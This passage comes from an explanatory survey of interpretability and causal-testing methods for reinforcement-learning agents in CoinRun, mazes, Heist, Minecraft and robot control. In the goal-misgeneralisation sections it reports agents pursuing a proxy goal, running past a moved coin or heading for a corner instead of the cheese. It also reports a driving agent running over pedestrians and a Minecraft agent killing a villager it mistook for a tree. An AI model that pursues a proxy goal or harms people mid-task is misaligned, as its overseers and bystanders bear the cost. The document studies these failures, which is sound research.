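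Real observations worked better. Hilton and colleagues sampled a few thousand images from the agent's play, far enough apart in time to differ, and recorded the activations of layer 2b. They then looked for useful directions with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of non-negative numbers as a product of two smaller ones:

$$X \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\quad H \ge 0.$$

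Each row of $X$ holds the channel activations at one position in one image. Each row of $H$ is a direction, and $W$ records how much of each direction is present at each position.

Suppose three positions have activations of (4, 2, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) reproduce them exactly. The first is present in amounts 2, 1 and 0 at the three positions, and the second in amounts 0, 0 and 3. Because the directions and amounts can't be negative, the method can add patterns together but can't cancel one against another. On the CoinRun agent, most directions were close to single channels.

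For each direction, Hilton and colleagues displayed the image patches that activated it most, limiting how many could come from the same position. They labelled some of the 16 directions as coins, steps, the left edges of boxes and the ends of platforms. Others were less clear, including one that responded either to a buzzsaw or to a platform.

CoinRun images also have a fixed layout that photographs lack. The agent is always in the centre and the speed squares in the top left corner, so a channel can detect one thing in the corner and something unrelated elsewhere. A second version of the method therefore picks the strongest patch separately for each position and assembles the patches into one picture. For the coin direction, this picture is blank on the left, where coins never appear, except for white squares in the top left corner. These squares show that the direction also responds when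 the agent is moving right at full speed, which a list of the strongest patches could easily have missed.

Like other dataset examples, these pictures can't separate causes from things that merely accompany them, and they show only situations that the agent reached.

### Factorising attributions

A direction can respond strongly to something that doesn't affect the agent's decisions, so Hilton and colleagues applied the factorisation to attributions instead of activations.

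They calculated the attributions with integrated gradients. Let $A(x)$ be the activations of layer 2b for image $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so that the value estimate is $V(x)=F(A(x))$. The attribution is

$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha\right)\odot A(x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The formula scales all the activations up from zero to their actual values, averages the slope of $F$ along the way, and multiplies the average by each activation. The results add up exactly to $V(x)-F(0)$, the amount by which the value estimate exceeds the estimate for a layer with no activity.

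Averaging the slope is useful when the effect of a unit levels off. Suppose the value estimate rises by 1 as a coin channel's activation goes from 0 to 1, and then stays constant. At an activation of 2 the slope is zero, so the simpler method of multiplying activation by slope gives a contribution of zero. The average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5, so integrated gradients multiply 2 by 0.5 and give the correct contribution of 1.

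Attributions can be negative and NMF can't handle negative numbers, so Hilton and colleagues split each attribution into positive and negative parts and entered them as separate rows. Four directions were enough to pick out buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. The first four directions from activations were less relevant to the game.

They built a viewer that colours each game image by these directions, and used it to investigate mistakes. They looked for possible mistakes at moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value function had predicted. At one moment the estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another it fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Both errors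 lasted one time step and did not affect play.

Some attributions had the wrong sign. The buzzsaw direction sometimes contributed positively at one position and negatively at the position beside it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlations in the game are the cause. If coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, for example, a network can raise its estimate by 2 points there by adding 1 for each, or by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall. In the second case, the wall's negative contribution would accurately describe the calculation, but someone could easily misread it to mean that the network treats walls as dangerous.

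### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

If a direction carries information about buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into them. Hilton and colleagues tested this by editing the weights. For a direction $v$, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\|v\|^2}$$

removes the part of a representation that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. They multiplied the weights of the next convolutional layer by $P$, so that this layer could no longer receive the direction. Since $v$ was close to a single channel, this was nearly the same as disconnecting that channel.

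They made one edit for buzzsaws and one for enemies moving left, and tested each version on 10,000 levels. For comparison, they also ran the original agent in a game with invisible buzzsaws. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent failed for each reason.

| Cause of failure | Original | Buzzsaw edit | Left-moving enemy edit | Original, invisible buzzsaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37 | 12.76 | 0.36 | 32.20 |
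| Enemy moving left | 0.16 | 0.16 | 4.69 | 0.05 |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Several or other | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The buzzsaw edit made buzzsaw failures 34 times as common and left other failures about as common as before. The enemy edit did not affect buzzsaw failures, so the damage in each case depended on the direction removed rather than on a general disturbance of the network. Most of the studies of agents' representations discussed earlier lack such a test.

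The enemy edit was less precise than the buzzsaw edit. Hilton and colleagues found no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but the number of levels it failed because of enemies moving right rose from 12 to 97. They note that enemies can turn round, which may explain the increase. An agent that fails to detect an approaching enemy may still be in its way after it has turned.

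The comparison with invisible buzzsaws shows that the network has ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the buzzsaw direction. Hiding the buzzsaws raised the failure rate by about 32 percentage points, while the edit raised it by about 12, or two fifths as much. Repeating the edit on further directions produced at most about half the effect of hiding the buzzsaws before other abilities suffered. The network has no connections that skip layers, so the remaining information about buzzsaws must pass through other channels of layer 2b, including some whose dataset examples may not show buzzsaws.

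### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found readable features mainly in layer 2b, which locates objects. The earlier layers seemed to have memorised colour patterns, and the later ones mixed objects in ways that were hard to describe. Like layer 2b, CoinRun's random generator works at the level of objects. It varies their positions, but draws them from a small set of images and never changes the rules of the game.

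This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis: a network usually develops readable features at a given level of abstraction, such as objects, when its training data vary enough at that level, and rarely does otherwise. A network trained on only a few situations can memorise them without learning general features. Variety alone is not enough, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

To test the hypothesis, they trained two agents at each of seven training-set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. They measured how many unseen levels each agent completed. Two researchers separately judged whether each of eight features per agent consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense.

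| Training levels | Unseen levels completed, % | Features judged interpretable, mean % | Lowest and highest of four ratings, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 20 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 67 | 13 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 14 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 90 | 35 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 97 | 68 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 99 | 85 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 84 | 70–96 |

Agents trained on 100 levels completed nearly all of those levels but only 63 per cent of new ones. For one such agent, the estimated chance of success rose smoothly during each level, as though the network had memorised how many steps were left. Its features concentrated on background objects.

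The two researchers often disagreed. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judged 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. Leaving out the higher figure would lower the average for 100 levels from 20 to 9 per cent and make the overall rise steeper. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that the raters were not fully blind, because they could recognise an agent trained on few levels by its smoothly rising value estimate. Hilton and colleagues stopped collecting ratings once the trend seemed clear, which could exaggerate it. They call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

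The trend is too large for these problems to explain easily, but it doesn't establish that generalisation produces readable features. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, completion of unseen levels rose by 11 points while interpretability did not rise. Between 3,000 and 30,000, completion rose by 9 points and interpretability by 50. Architecture also affects how readable the features are. Hilton and colleagues used five convolutional layers instead of the twelve in an earlier design, and report that this concentrated the readable features in one layer. With twelve layers and the same level diversity, the readable features were spread out and mixed with less readable ones.

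It is also unclear what would refute the hypothesis, because nobody has defined how much diversity is enough. The submarine unit in Seaquest could be a counterexample, since Atari games have no procedurally generated levels. It could also fit the hypothesis, since the submarine and its enemies appear in thousands of different arrangements, which arguably makes the game diverse at the level of objects. Settling such cases would require measuring a game's diversity before examining the agent.

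No one appears to have published a replication or direct refutation of the experiment with different numbers of levels. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems for interpretability researchers, names the CoinRun study as one of two papers that motivate its section on reinforcement learning. Hilton and colleagues released the weights of all the agents in the experiment, so someone could repeat the ratings without training anything. Whoever does this could fix the number of ratings in advance and use raters who see only the dataset examples.

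### Synthesising states with a generative model

Because ordinary ascent had failed, Rupprecht and colleagues used a learned image prior. They collected 10,000 frames by letting a trained agent play with one action in ten chosen at random, then trained a variational autoencoder on those frames. Its encoder turns a frame into a distribution over 100 numbers, and its decoder turns a sample of those numbers back into a frame. They could then search the 100 numbers instead of the pixels.

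A standard autoencoder of this kind makes blurry pictures that lose small objects. If Pong's ball covers 4 of 7,056 pixels, it contributes less than 0.1 per cent of an average over the frame, so training hardly penalises leaving it out. The loss for a frame $s$ and its reconstruction $\hat s$ therefore has three parts:

$$L(s) = \sum_i m_i(s)\,(\hat s_i-s_i)^2 \;+\; \eta\,\|A(\hat s)-A(s)\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\text{KL}.$$

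The weight $m_i$ is larger for pixels to which the agent's policy is more sensitive, such as those showing the ball. The second term compares the agent's outputs $A$ for the two frames, so it favours reconstructions that produce the same response from the agent as the original. The third term keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard Gaussian, so that random numbers also decode into plausible frames.

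To test the generator, Rupprecht and colleagues made the agent play from reconstructed frames. These are its average scores over 20 games:

| Frames the agent receives | Pong | Q*bert | Atlantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 14 | 64 | 108 |
| From a standard autoencoder | −8 | 26 | 95 |
| With weighted pixels only | 4 | 28 | 98 |
| From the full method | 14 | 31 | 109 |

The reconstructions preserved everything the agent needed in Pong. In Q*bert, the agent lost half its score, so the generator was leaving out or distorting something important, and its pictures are less reliable.

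The search can look for states in which the agent assigns a high value to one action, low values to all of them, or very different values to its best and worst actions. To make the highest value $q_i$ easier to optimise, Rupprecht and colleagues use a smooth version of it,

$$M(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_i e^{\beta q_i}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ brings $M$ closer to the true maximum. For values of 1 and 3 and $\beta=1$, $M$ is 2.76. Minimising it finds states in which even the best action looks bad. These targets are all outputs, so the pictures show what the agent expects or prefers in a state and not what a hidden unit detects.

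In Seaquest, the states that maximised the value of each action often showed very little oxygen, even for actions other than moving up to the surface. Rupprecht and colleagues concluded that the agent hadn't learned the importance of surfacing. When they watched it play, suffocation was indeed its main cause of death. However, an agent that often suffocates also adds many low-oxygen frames to the generator's training data, so the generator may produce such frames whatever the target. Random samples from the generator would have shown how common these frames are without any target.

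They also trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed only when it was safe. They generated 16 states in which the agent expected a low return. These states showed other cars and traffic lights but no imminent collision with a person, so they predicted that the agent hadn't learned to avoid people. In a second simulator, where distracted pedestrians stepped into the road, the agent ran them over.

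The prediction was correct, but the generated states were weak evidence for it. The generator had learned from an environment where nobody stepped in front of the car, so it might have been unable to generate such a scene for any agent. One could test whether this agent was indifferent to pedestrians by pasting a person into the road in a real frame and recording how its value estimate and its decision to brake change.

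Rupprecht and colleagues report that in 73 per cent of generated driving frames, more than a fifth of the pixels differed by at least 25 per cent from those in the closest training frame. The generator was therefore not just copying its training frames, although blur and drawing errors also count as differences. It also made reasonable pictures of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game the agent had failed to learn, so a good picture is not evidence that the agent understands the scene.

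### Optimising whole trajectories

A single generated frame can't show behaviour that extends over time. *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, a set of slides by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, presented by Lee Sharkey, describes a further difficulty that arises when agents use their surroundings as a memory. For example, an agent that turns on a light in a room can later tell from the light that it has been there. This information passes through the environment, and gradients can't normally flow back through a game program.

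They therefore trained a recurrent network to imitate CoinRun and connected the agent to it with the agent's weights fixed. The combined system is differentiable from beginning to end. One can then adjust the numbers $z$ from which the simulation starts so that the whole sequence has some property. One of their targets was the change in value between the first and second halves of a sequence of $T$ steps:

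$$\max_z\; \frac{2}{T}\left(\sum_{t>T/2} V_t-\sum_{t\le T/2} V_t\right).$$

Minimising the same quantity finds sequences in which the agent's prospects suddenly get worse. Other targets were particular sequences of actions and the activations of single units in the agent's recurrent layer.

*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft about the same approach, reports that most of these single units were hard to interpret even with realistic sequences. Directions found by analysing which units vary together looked more meaningful, but the draft has placeholders where it should describe them. If a realistic generator does not make single units readable, the shortcut explanation is incomplete, because unrealistic images are not the only obstacle. The units may also respond to mixtures of things.

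The draft describes a test similar to the CoinRun edit. Whenever the agent's recurrent activations moved in the direction associated with buzzsaws, the researchers moved them in the direction for boxes instead, and the agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. In a second test, they replaced the direction for a chasm containing an island with the one for an empty chasm, and the agent fell into chasms more often. The draft attributes the falls to the agent expecting to land on an island, but that explanation fits the opposite replacement. The evidence from both tests is anecdotal because the draft gives no figures.

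The researchers removed CoinRun's backgrounds to make the game easier to simulate. Even so, the simulator sometimes continued a game after the agent had reached the coin, so a picture from a long sequence may reflect a simulator error rather than a habit of the agent. Replaying the same actions in the real game from a matching start would reveal such errors. The simulated agent also always took its most probable action, which excludes rarer behaviour.

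### Sparse autoencoders on agents

Sparse autoencoders can deal with mixed units without synthesising anything. DuPlessie (2025) trained them on small DQNs that play Ms. Pac-Man and presented the results in *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, slides from a research programme for school students at MIT. Some latents were interpretable. One responded to similar positions in the maze and made the agent more likely to move in certain directions.

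Many other latents were dead, meaning that they never activated. DuPlessie notes that in language models, fewer dead latents usually suggest a better model. Across 24 DQNs, however, the best players consistently had about 400 to 550 live latents, which DuPlessie suggests may be the natural number of features for the game and network. The relationship is loose, accounting for a third of the variation, and the range includes 512, the number of units in the layer. The count could therefore reflect the layer's size, or a failure of the autoencoders, as DuPlessie also acknowledges.

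Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, chose a task whose hidden structure they knew. In the Game of Hidden Rules, an agent puts objects into four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move. One of two rules applies in each game, and the rules assign every shape to different buckets:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
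| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The agent, a small transformer, is never told directly which rule applies. Its best strategy is to try a move that fits one rule and switch to the other rule if the game rejects the move. With nine objects on the board, this strategy averages half a mistake per game, or 0.056 mistakes per object. The agent follows this strategy in the games that Tan and colleagues show.

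They trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's activations from the moments when it made a decision, and compared the autoencoder's latents with eight concepts, the four shapes and four buckets that the agent could choose. A latent's precision for a concept is the share of its activations that occur when the concept is present. For each concept, they took all latents with a precision of at least 0.8 and measured recall, the share of the concept's occurrences when at least one of these latents was active. Recall averaged 0.79 for shapes and 1.00 for buckets.

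The perfect score for buckets is less impressive than it looks, because when any of the latents selected for a bucket was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51 per cent of the time. This can happen when the latents activate correctly on the same decisions but incorrectly on different ones. If ten latents all activate on the same 20 decisions correctly, and each activates incorrectly on three decisions that no other latent does, each has a precision of 0.87, but the group has a precision of 0.40. Tan and colleagues also trained their autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores, which encourages latents that represent the chosen bucket.

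Individual latents give a better idea of the agent's strategy. One was active at the start of games when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. These moves succeeded about half the time, as expected for a first guess. Another was active when the agent put squares in bucket 2, and those moves were consistently correct. However, the hidden rule is not among the eight concepts, and the study does not report removing a latent to see whether the agent stops switching. Tan and colleagues restrict their main conclusion to this two-rule setting.

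Other work in 2026 applied the method to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and produce movements. The reason is again that units are mixed. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives the example of a robot's gripper, whose action spreads over several units. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) addresses dead latents by training them to reproduce what the active ones leave out.

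*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) looks for latents associated with success or failure, using an autoencoder trained on 500 task attempts. The autoencoder has 2,048 latents, of which at most 64 can be active at once. Even if none were related to failure, about 100 would pass a 5 per cent significance test by chance. The hundreds of moments within each attempt add little evidence because they all share the same outcome. A latent that seems to predict failure therefore needs checking on new attempts. Suppressing it during an attempt would show whether it contributes to the failure or only accompanies it.

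## Checking whether a reading holds in new situations

A description of a unit or a map of states can fit every recorded example and still fail to predict what the agent does when things that always occurred together no longer do. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that looks for coins earns the same reward as one that simply runs right. Recordings of ordinary play may not show which of the two a researcher is studying.

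### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them with the coin at random reachable places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what the reward was meant to encourage. If an agent dies or gets stuck, its skills have failed, which is a different problem.

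An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.1 per cent of them, compared with 55.5 per cent for a policy that chose at random between running right and two diagonal moves to the right. The gap is too large to be chance over so many levels, but Armstrong and colleagues think the agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

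Langosco and colleagues used a better baseline, a policy that cannot see the coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than this policy would, so the coin may have influenced the agent's route somewhat.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels changed the agent's behaviour a great deal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. The original training used 100,000 varied layouts, but it didn't teach the agent to do this because the coin's position never varied. The kind of diversity that Hilton and colleagues link to readable features therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent pursues the intended goal.

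### What the coin direction had suggested

*Understanding RL Vision*, by Hilton and colleagues, described a direction in layer 2b whose dataset examples showed coins, and attributions in which coins raised the value estimate. The team that had moved the coins ran Hilton's published agent in their altered levels, and it also went to the end and collected coins only by accident. This was evidence against the natural reading of the earlier results, that the agent was looking for coins.

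The team then repeated Hilton's analysis on images from the altered levels. Coins generally no longer received positive attribution, and no single direction corresponded to them. Coins appeared among the examples for several directions, sometimes together with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

Hilton replied that the coin direction might still exist. The team had used the altered levels both to choose the directions and to calculate attributions, so the method could have missed a direction with a weaker effect on value. He suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and measuring them on the altered ones. If the attribution did fall, the earlier layers might be activating the direction less, or the later layers might be weighting it less. The altered levels also came from a slightly different version of CoinRun, without the squares that show the agent's speed, so they differed from Hilton's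 training levels in more than the coin.

Hilton also warned that an object can appear in most of a direction's dataset examples even if it adds little to the direction's activation. If a wall at the end of a level adds 3 to the activation and a coin adds 0.5, images with both reach 3.5 and fill the list of strongest examples. The direction then looks like a coin detector, although a coin without a wall gives only 0.5. His own example was the direction labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". All its dataset examples contained buzzsaws, but during play it often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby.

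The background shape that Hilton's agent briefly mistook for a coin was also next to a wall. Editing the wall out of that image would show how much the mistake depended on the wall.

### Detecting, valuing and steering

A network may detect coins without its value estimate depending on them, and its value estimate may depend on them without the policy steering towards them. Each claim needs its own test:

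| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A direction detects coins | Add and remove coins in many surroundings and record the activation | The activation follows the wall or the ground |
| The value estimate depends on coins | Add and remove coins and record the estimate | The estimate stays the same |
| The policy steers by coins | Move the coin and record the agent's route | The route stays the same |

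Langosco and colleagues tested an agent's value estimate on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. Hilton and colleagues studied a different agent, so this result doesn't show that their attributions were wrong.

Another experiment compared the value estimate with the policy. The estimate was highest when the agent was touching the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent that steered by its value estimate should have stayed at the wall or returned to it. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and every time it went through and kept moving right, so the true rate of stopping is probably below 3 per cent.

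The policy and the value function share their convolutional layers but have separate outputs, and the agent doesn't use the value estimate to choose its actions during play. An attribution to the value function can therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to what the agent will do.

### Redirecting a maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited the activations of another agent from the goal-misgeneralisation study to see whether they could redirect it. The agent is a mouse in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes towards the corner.

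Mini and colleagues first tried to predict the agent's choice from the maze, using about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide. A statistical model based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after allowing for the length of the route, although only the route should matter to an ideal agent.

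They then looked at a 128-channel layer about halfway through the network, where each channel is a 16-by-16 grid. They picked out by eye 11 channels that were active at the cheese's position. If these channels encode only that position, replacing their activations with those from another maze should not change the agent's behaviour when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the cheese is in a different place in the other maze, the agent should behave as though it had moved there.

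Over 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11 per cent when they were the same. The description is therefore partly right, but the changes with matching positions show that the channels also carry something else. In the 60 per cent of cases where the positions differed and the action stayed the same, the old and new positions may sometimes have called for the same move.

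As a control, they replaced 11 randomly chosen channels. The table gives the average change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the position of the cheese could differ. The difference is small, and Mini and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect a larger one if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. The control matches the number of channels but not the size of the change. Channels with strong activations may change more when replaced, which could explain why the cheese channels had a larger effect even with the cheese in the same place.

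Their most striking edit changed one activation out of 32,768. They set one position in channel 55 to 5.5, and the agent often went towards the corresponding part of the maze. To measure how well this worked, they took the path of $n$ steps from the start to the chosen square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right moves:

$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}.$$

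Averaged over all the squares of 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, $P$ was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for an edit to all 11 channels. These are not success rates. With a probability of 0.647 at every step, the agent would have a 1.3 per cent chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong step, and with 0.695 it would have a 2.6 per cent chance. The agent can still arrive after a wrong step, so a count of arrivals would be easier to interpret.

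Placing real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of locating cheese. Similarly, the CoinRun agent could still detect some buzzsaws after the buzzsaw edit.

Mini and colleagues also calculated a "cheese vector", the activations with cheese in the maze minus those without it. Subtracting it at the decision squares of 100 mazes made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top right corner worked when they added it but not when they subtracted it. Testing only addition or only subtraction therefore doesn't show what the other would do.

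Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a maze network from the same source using activation maps and saliency maps. They found no map in an early layer that singled out the cheese, although Mini and colleagues had found 11 channels that did so deeper in the network. Failing to find a feature by eye in one layer is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

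Trim and Grayston also built mazes in which two explanations predicted different moves. In a maze without cheese, the agent moved up with a probability of over 80 per cent, which could mean it prefers going up or is heading for the corner. In a maze where heading for the corner meant moving left, it moved left with a probability of 96 per cent. They then tested whether the corner might be a stop on the way to the cheese. When they started the agent in the corner, it moved left towards the cheese with a probability below 10 per cent, which counts against that idea. Each test used a single maze, so the results need repeating on many mazes.

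### An agent with several targets

Not every agent has separate channels for its targets, like the cheese channels. In Heist, another Procgen game, an agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order to open locks and reach a gem. Researchers at the University of Cape Town found that the same channels in a Heist agent responded to all four objects, but with a different average activation for each.

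The researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. With its activations unchanged, the agent took the blue key first in 93 per cent of trials. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one convolutional layer, it went to the green key in 94 per cent. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52 per cent.

The researchers propose that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze the agent has yet to visit, and that these activations rise towards zero as it collects the objects. Adding a constant would then imitate a later stage of the game, when the green key comes next. But subtracting a constant should imitate an earlier stage, and they are unsure why it leads to the red key. They also had to find which amounts worked by trial and error, and these edits produce activations that the network doesn't normally have.

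The researchers got better evidence from a different edit, which set the activations in three of the four arms to zero, a value within the normal range. The agent then always went to the remaining arm. When the researchers shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent still avoided the edited regions, whichever object was there, so the edit acts on places rather than particular objects. Most of these results come from one saved version of one small network.

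### A Minecraft agent

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studies VPT, a much larger agent that plays Minecraft from the screen. VPT has 250 million parameters and combines a convolutional network with a transformer. It learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then through reinforcement learning on making a diamond pickaxe. It usually begins by chopping the nearest tree.

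Gradient ascent produced edges and simple colours for the first convolutional layer and more complex textures for the fifth. Jucys and colleagues also displayed the fifth layer's activations for a scene with a villager in brown clothes under tree leaves. The activations showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree, which suggests that the network may confuse the two.

Researchers tested the agent, VPT, by holding a villager still under leaves and logs, where the tree trunk would be. VPT punched the villager to death in about 30 per cent of episodes. The idea came from the general tendency of image models to rely on misleading cues, so the test isn't an example of a visualisation predicting behaviour. Changing the villager's clothes or removing the leaves would show which part of the scene matters.

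Researchers took the Minecraft agent VPT's activations for a tree, subtracted its activations for an empty field, and added three times the difference to an early transformer layer. VPT then kept punching the air with no tree nearby. When they subtracted the same vector instead, VPT didn't punch a tree directly in front of it. They don't report how often either edit worked. Adding the vector also left VPT unable to do tasks it had managed before. Without a random vector of the same size for comparison, we can't tell how much of the change is specific to trees.

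In another experiment, researchers set each of 8,192 attention outputs to zero, one at a time, throughout a 300-frame recording. These changes affected the probability of attacking only when the agent was uncertain whether to attack. A unit that has no effect when the agent is almost certain what to do may still matter at other moments.

Jucys and colleagues also found that a single episode can be misleading. On the first attempt at one test, VPT picked up the logs it had been given for a crafting table, dropped them and went to find trees. The researchers had to run more than 500 further episodes to see this again.

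### How to run the test

These experiments suggest a procedure, illustrated here with a direction that seems to detect coins:

1. Write down a prediction and a competing one before running the test. If the agent steers by coins, it might collect a moved coin in 90 per cent of levels. If it only runs right, the rate should be close to that of a policy that can't see the coin.
2. Break the correlation in the environment. Make four versions of each screen, with a coin, a wall, both and neither, and keep everything else the same. Record the activation, the value estimate and the action separately.
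3. Change the direction inside the network, by removing it, adding it, or replacing it with its value from another state. Include moments when the agent is uncertain, and test increases and decreases separately.
4. Compare the edit with a random change of equal size. If the edit adds a vector $d$ to the activations $h$, the control is
$$h' = h + \|d\|\,\frac{g}{\|g\|},$$
where $g$ is a random vector. A network may be insensitive to most random directions, so a stricter control takes the difference between two ordinary states and scales it to the same length.
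5. Measure abilities that the edit should leave alone. An agent that no longer collects coins because it can no longer jump hasn't confirmed anything about coins.
6. Use new levels, and report how often the prediction failed and how many edits were tried. A behaviour that occurs in one episode out of 500 takes about 1,500 episodes to observe with 95 per cent probability.

### Robots and other newer agents

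Most of this evidence comes from small convolutional agents in games. The maze network has 3.5 million parameters, and even VPT is a single agent in one game. Two agents that start training from different random weights may behave differently in unfamiliar situations, so a test of one doesn't show how the other will behave.

Researchers have begun running similar tests on the vision-language-action models that control robots. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, matched vectors in the feed-forward layers to words in the model's vocabulary and grouped vectors with related meanings, such as speed or direction. They then changed the activations of these vectors while the robot was acting. They report that they could steer its behaviour without further training, both in simulation with OpenVLA and on a physical arm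 with π0.

*RoboIRS* (2026) derives a vector from successful and failed attempts at a task and adds it between transformer blocks. If the successful attempts also had easier starting positions, the vector may partly represent those positions. Matching the starting positions of successful and failed attempts, or testing the vector on new positions, would help to distinguish success from starting position.

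*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses activation patching to examine how two robot models respond to changed instructions. This method replaces activations in one run with those from another, as Mini and colleagues did with mazes. The paper also cites a study of five such robot models by Grant and colleagues, who found that averaging activations across input positions destroyed information needed for action, even though the reconstruction looked accurate. Averaging activations before making a map could lose the same information. One check is to test whether the robot can still do the task using the reconstructed activations.

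These robot studies edit internal directions and don't test maps of states. None of the experiments above involves an agent that works through text and software tools. Repeated tests also take more processor time as agents grow. One VPT episode takes about 15 minutes of it, so 1,500 episodes would take about 375 hours for each version of the agent.
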